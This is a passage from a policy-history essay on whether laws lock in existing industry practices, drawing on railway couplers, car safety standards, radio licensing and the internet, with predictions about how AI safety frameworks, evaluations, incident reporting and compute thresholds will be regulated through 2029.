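The American coupler is the main counterexample to the idea that compatibility and past spending decide what a law will do. Most freight cars still used the link and pin in the 1880s, and they had to couple with cars from other companies, but Congress banned it anyway. Once every railroad faced the same deadline, compatibility began to favour the change. Compatibility explains why companies wait for one another to change, but it does not predict whether a legislature will require them all to do so.

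### Organised incumbents

The best-known explanation is regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He expected companies to prefer barriers against newcomers over subsidies, because newcomers would share in the subsidies. The board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

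Stigler also offered statistics on truck weight limits, which every state had in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. Stigler estimated that, after allowing for farm trucks and road quality, states where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer had weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheeled trucks. He took this to mean that railroads got tight limits where trucks threatened them most.

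Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so concern for safety could produce the same pattern. They add that Stigler did not foresee the deregulation of airlines and trucking that followed within about a decade, or the wave of environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

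The historian Gabriel Kolko made a similar case in the 1960s, arguing that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916 because they could not keep rates and profits stable by themselves. In a reply named after Kolko's book, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Harbeson (1967) contrasts this with the usual view that farmers and shippers demanded protection and the railroads fought it. Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* objects that businessmen often proposed mild laws because they feared harsh ones.

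That objection fits the couplers well. Railroad managers resisted a federal law for most of the period, and their trade body supported one only when it wanted to be rid of conflicting state rules. One document from those months does support the capture theorists. In December 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Olney called the commission's supervision "almost entirely nominal" and expected it to grow friendlier to the railroads with age. Nine weeks later Congress told the commission to announce the drawbar height that the railroads' association chose, and the commission later extended the coupler deadline twice. But the final deadline held, and coupling injuries then fell sharply.

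Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, treat Olney's letter as weak evidence because it records a prediction, not what the commission did. They define regulation as captured when the regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation.

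The seat standard does not get past the first step of that test. Most manufacturers opposed stronger seats, but NHTSA was also reasonably worried about whiplash, so nobody has established what the public interest required. The standard's long life also proves little, because, as Carpenter and Moss note, a stable rule may reflect inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing anything in the American system.

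Radio is a weaker case than it once looked. The commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcasting band protected existing stations from competition, but it is much less convincing evidence than it seemed for Hazlett's account of a bargain between broadcasters and politicians. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* (Moss and Lackow, 2008) found that every major interest group publicly opposed a wider band, and that the broadcasters themselves were divided. According to ProMarket, makers of radio sets had their own reason to oppose it, since new frequencies might have made their receivers obsolete. There is still some evidence of favoured access, because the new commission met executives and engineers from NBC and CBS in unpublicised sessions, according to the history website Bunk. Such access could explain the choice of stations for clear channels better than it explains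 the width of the band.

Decker and Moss (2013), in *Capturing History*, a later version of the same research, identify a risk of circular reasoning in this literature. Stigler suggested inferring a policy's true purpose from who benefited from it. A historian who does that and then cites the purpose as evidence for Stigler's theory has only assumed the theory.

Two other cases count against capture as a general explanation. The Senate passed the car safety bill of 1966 by 76 votes to 0 while General Motors was in disgrace, and Europe made something like YouTube's filter compulsory after YouTube had campaigned against the measure. A law can therefore codify an incumbent's practice against the incumbent's wishes, though it may still suit large companies afterwards. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which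 rules that do improve safety can still put small firms at a disadvantage because large firms can bear the costs much more easily. The exemptions for small services in European law suggest that legislators had noticed this disadvantage.

### Deadlines and thin expertise

The car standards of 1967 are the best example of regulators copying existing rules under time pressure. The agency had 144 days, and it took most of its text from government purchasing rules and engineering societies. Something similar happened with the drawbar height, which Congress wanted set within ninety days, and in radio, where five commissioners had nearly 700 stations to sort out and started from Hoover's list.

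Haste does not explain the British choice of gauge. The commissioners held trials and took evidence for months, and they still recommended the common gauge although they knew that several engineers preferred a wider track. Haste does not explain the stability-control rule either, because by 2007 the car safety agency was about forty years old and had plenty of engineers. It also cannot explain why a rule lasts after the deadline has passed. Congress ordered revised car standards for January 1968, and the seat figure survived that revision and every later one.

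Congress knew no more about engineering in 1893 than in 1966, but it described the result it wanted instead of copying the usual coupler. Any railroad official could check that result by watching two cars couple and uncouple. Lawmakers without expertise therefore do not have to copy existing practice if they can state what they want in terms that are easy to check. Such terms are harder to write for AI, because nobody can inspect a finished model and see that it will not help someone build a weapon.

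### Courts that favour proven practice

Judges can also push regulators towards equipment already on the road, as they did when they asked for real-world evidence about antilock truck brakes, which hardly any trucks had. This is a good explanation for some of NHTSA's later caution, but for little else. The agency copied existing standards in 1967, before any court had ruled on one. In radio, a court ended the licensing practice that Hoover had built up. In 2003, judges threw out the weaker option that NHTSA had allowed in its tire-pressure rule.

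The coupler case is again an exception. The Supreme Court went against common practice when it rejected the mismatched automatic couplers that had led to the brakeman Johnson losing a hand.

### Why the coupler was different

None of the four explanations predicts the coupler law, and three predict the opposite. The case was unusual in several ways. The injuries were frequent and easy to count, and a president could quote the figures to Congress. Railroads had tested a better design for almost twenty years, the trade association had endorsed it, and the patent holder had given up part of its rights. Campaigners outside the companies then pressed for a fixed deadline.

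Other cases fit this pattern to some extent. In 1966, campaigners were just as effective and road deaths far outnumbered coupling deaths, but many hazards had no agreed replacement design, and the agency kept most of the existing equipment. The passive-restraint rules of the early 1970s were backed by strong safety arguments but little proven technology, and they failed in court or with the public. When the 2025 law on intimate images passed, the victims were visible and platforms already knew how to remove a picture.

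A law seems more likely to replace a common practice when the harm is already visible, a workable alternative exists, and somebody outside the industry demands the change. This generalisation comes from the cases themselves, so it deserves less trust than one that had predicted them.

### Predictions for six AI practices

Some of what these cases suggest about AI has already happened. California and New York wrote the published safety framework into law almost unchanged, as one would expect for a cheap and common practice, so that outcome doesn't test the predictions. The table covers the period to the end of 2029.

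| Practice | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | New laws will require one and leave nearly all of the content to the company | A binding law that fixes the level of risk or the safeguards a framework must contain |
| Self-chosen risk thresholds | Companies will keep setting their own unless a serious incident or a legislature forces a change | The largest developers adopt one shared limit, with outside checks, and neither has forced them |
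| Developer-run tests | If a rule names a particular test, it will still name it after developers have stopped relying on it | A regulator replaces such a test within a year |
| Outside evaluation | In the United States it will remain on terms that developers set | Most large developers let evaluators publish findings without approval, with no law requiring it |
| Incident reporting | Developers will report few incidents, and the first legal definitions will last until an embarrassing event falls outside them | Regular reports from several developers, or a wider definition adopted without such an event |
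| Compute threshold | California and New York will still use 10^26 operations | Either state changes the figure or stops using compute |

The prediction about frameworks rests on the car cases. A company that already publishes a framework has little reason to oppose a law requiring one, just as car manufacturers had little reason to oppose a rule requiring wipers when every car already had them. Such a law also lets legislators claim a result without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The prediction will be wrong if Congress passes something like the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval of advanced models before release.

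A weak requirement can do harm if it blocks stronger ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the governor after the veto of SB 1047, gives the example of tobacco. Cigarette companies lobbied for the first federal rule, a one-line warning on each packet, in place of something stronger. Federal law then pre-empted tougher efforts by the states. The 1966 car safety Act limited the states in much the same way. The main AI bills in Congress would not override stronger state laws, but companies facing several sets of rules usually come to want a single set, as the railroads did.

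Thresholds are harder, because a binding threshold can stop a company from releasing a product. Railroads knew about the injuries from link-and-pin couplers for decades but did very little until Congress set a deadline. In 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, at a time when no competitor was bound by a similar one.

One good example of practitioners restraining themselves comes from biology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, describes how biologists in the early 1970s learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that altered microbes might spread and cause cancer. Leading scientists voluntarily halted some of their experiments and asked others to do the same, and university and industry laboratories complied. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions,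 which American guidelines then adopted. So a field can set its own limits, and a law can codify them later.

The Asilomar pause may not be easy to repeat. The scientists expected it to be short, and they were a community with shared interests. In 2018, scientists agreed that human embryos should not be edited for pregnancy, but they were not such a close community, and a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him. AI developers compete for customers and investors, which makes them less like the biologists and more like the railroads. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits is a direct test of the prediction, which is wrong if OpenAI's main competitors accept such limits and let outsiders verify them without a law or disaster prompting them.

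The prediction about tests comes from rules such as the steering-column standard, which still names an engineering document from June 1980. The prediction applies only if a regulator names a test. The state laws don't name one, and the EU's Code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, so there may never be a case to check it against.

Outside evaluation faces the same problem as antilock truck brakes in the 1970s, when a court wanted evidence from road use that only a rule requiring the brakes was likely to produce. Evaluators need access and steady work before they can show that their methods are reliable, but the EU Code excuses developers from outside evaluation if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. If the Commission interprets that exemption narrowly, Europe could provide the experience evaluators need, as it did for antilock brakes.

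*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a CSIS paper, describes a discouraging precedent for AI incident reporting. Many companies joined an American government scheme for sharing information on cyber threats, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. Firms feared punishment and bad publicity. CSIS thinks aviation has done better, because airlines and manufacturers report to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates the reports anonymously. Unlike the cyber scheme, the new AI laws penalise companies that fail to report, so the comparison could be too gloomy.

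The last prediction is perhaps the safest. The 2,500-pound limit, the 3,300 inch-pounds for seats and the 34½ inches for drawbars all lasted longer than anyone intended, and the 10^26 figure began as a placeholder. Its rationale is already weakening because developers now gain a good deal from methods it does not count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that large training runs made it easy for governments to see who was building advanced systems and to regulate a few big companies, and that both advantages would shrink if progress came from other methods.

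The seat and steering-column limits became easier to meet as cars improved, but a compute threshold catches more developers as computing gets cheaper, so pressure to raise it should grow. California's Department of Technology must also recommend changes every year from January 2027, although the legislature can ignore them. An agency can revise a requirement when it has the power to do so, as the ICC did when it raised the required share of cars with power brakes twice between 1905 and 1910. On that precedent, the EU's figure should change before California's, because the Commission can amend it without new legislation. If California's changes first, how a number enters the law matters less than the earlier cases suggest.

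### How AI differs from railways and radio

AI has no equivalent of the million freight cars that needed new couplers, because companies replace their leading models within months and can drop a bad test at the next release. Compatibility also matters little, since one company's safety framework does not have to work with another's. It matters slightly more for the laws themselves. New York adopted much of California's wording, and a company that has built its paperwork around one text will not want a second, different one. If AI practices prove as durable as the seat standard, the cause will almost certainly be the law or the companies' preference for it, because no hardware will hold them in place.

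The small number of developers could make voluntary agreements easier to reach. Twenty car manufacturers agreed on automatic braking and kept their promise, and the Southern railroads converted their track in two days because a cartel organised it. But small groups also find it easier to lobby together, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI firms could gain great influence over a central regulator without any corruption. The number of developers may rise if *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* is right that new methods could bring more companies to the frontier. That would weaken the companies' political unity and make voluntary agreements harder to reach.

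The most serious difference between frontier AI and the earlier cases is how the harm might arrive. Coupling accidents killed hundreds of people a year and road crashes killed about 50,000, so anyone could measure whether a rule was working and try again if it wasn't. Congress regulated steamboats through the same trial and error, with heavy loss of life. In 1838, after a boiler explosion near Cincinnati, it required inspections but gave inspectors no standards. In 1852, it wrote detailed standards 33 days after a steamboat wreck on the Hudson killed at least 70 people. It created a central inspection service only in 1871, six years after the *Sultana* exploded with more than 2,400 people on board.

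That was slow, but the country survived each disaster and could learn from it. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe without a similar run of smaller accidents first. Vermeer cautions that descriptions of such catastrophes have been less detailed than the scenarios for nuclear war, which makes them harder to base policy on. If the researchers are right, a weak early practice that lasts for thirty years would be far more dangerous in AI than in car seats. There may also be no equivalent of the injury tables that persuaded Congress in 1893.

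AI rules also have to control things that are easy to copy. Vermeer recounts how American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software, partly because nobody could contain knowledge of the algorithms. Once a model's weights are published, copies can spread to places where inspectors can't find them, unlike a weld or a drawbar.

### Does history support acting early?

People draw opposite conclusions from cases like these. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices endure, so governments should act while change is still easy. Their main example is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its conventions spread along with their weaknesses. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It disabled or compromised 5 to 10 percent of them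 in a day. Morris was convicted under a 1986 computer-crime law, but the weaknesses remained, which Bommasani and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity.

Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project about a draft of the report, calls this bad history. The report's evidence of early warnings is a 1976 article on computer crime that mostly concerned operating systems. Personal computers and the Internet Protocol did not yet exist, and nobody was planning a public global network. Mueller thinks people can anticipate developments three or four years ahead at most, and that a regulator controlling the early network would have protected the telephone companies. Governments did sponsor OSI, an official rival to the internet's protocols, but it lost to the protocols engineers already had working.

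Mueller is right about the dates. The June version of the report still places the warnings "decades earlier in the history of the internet", which cannot be true of a network that opened to a wider public in the 1980s. But Mueller accepts path dependence, and says that choices made in ignorance constrain the people who come later. Mueller disagrees with the report about whether anyone can choose well in time.

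The older cases give some support to each side. In January 1926 Senator Howell saw that radio stations would soon claim to own their frequencies, and by early 1927 Congress had made them sign the claim away. Howell was right, but he was looking only months ahead, on a question of law. Nobody in 1967 could have chosen the right strength for a car seat, because the evidence on whiplash came later. Most of the AI questions, such as what a framework should contain next year, fall within Mueller's own limit of three or four years, but the choice of a permanent number does not.

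In *Regulating AI*, the economist Callander (2025) gives a different reason to act quickly. Regulators learn about a technology by watching companies use it, but the companies gain money, employees and political allies in the meantime. By the time a policymaker knows the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. The first companies can also lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers who expect this may copy those methods to avoid a political fight, leaving promising alternatives untried.

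Callander proposes giving an independent agency clear authority in advance, or keeping money, jobs and public sympathy from accumulating in the same firms.

This theory comes without a test, and two of the seven cases fit it poorly. Railroads in 1893 and car manufacturers in 1966 were old, rich and well connected, and Congress regulated both over their objections. Their size may still have softened the rules, since most of the first car standards required equipment already in production. The idea that newcomers face pressure to conform is more interesting, and AI will provide evidence on it. If developers with unusual methods find that evaluation rules fit only the leading companies' models, that will support Callander's proposed mechanism.

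Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also fears that early rules can lock in designs and protect incumbents, but draws the opposite lesson. Dickinson would rely on general law about fraud, injury and contract, and let judges adapt it case by case. But early practices can last for decades under general law, with no statute protecting them. The doctrine of assumption of risk, which helped the link and pin survive, was general law. CSIS points out that disputes over faulty software still depend largely on licence agreements that the companies write, because neither courts nor Congress ever settled a standard of care.

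Dickinson's argument is stronger against detailed rules, such as a named test, than against a duty to publish or report.

Vermeer compares several technologies rather than choosing a single analogy. The comparison covers whether each one is dangerous, has both civil and military uses, is costly to develop, and depends on physical things that a government can control. Nuclear technology has all four features, while encryption is neither costly to develop nor dependent on things a government can control. AI that needs enormous resources might suit something like nuclear governance, while powerful AI that anyone can run would be closer to genetic engineering. These features are also useful for comparing the seven cases. Cars and couplers were visibly dangerous, but neither was a weapon, and a small foreign competitor could not get either by downloading it.

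These writers all chose their examples, as does anyone who uses railways, cars, radio and the internet, so the four industries are not a random sample. Historians have studied them because their early arrangements lasted or caused a public fight, and practices that disappeared quietly left fewer records. The cases are not independent either, since three of the industries supply two cases each and six of the seven cases concern mainly American law. Other choices would give a different impression. In 1865, for example, Britain required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of two miles per hour in towns. This early law fixed no industry practice in place, and Parliament abandoned it in 1896.

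The seven cases show that codification can lead to lock-in, though the coupler case shows that it does not always do so. Seven cases are not enough to establish how often it happens.
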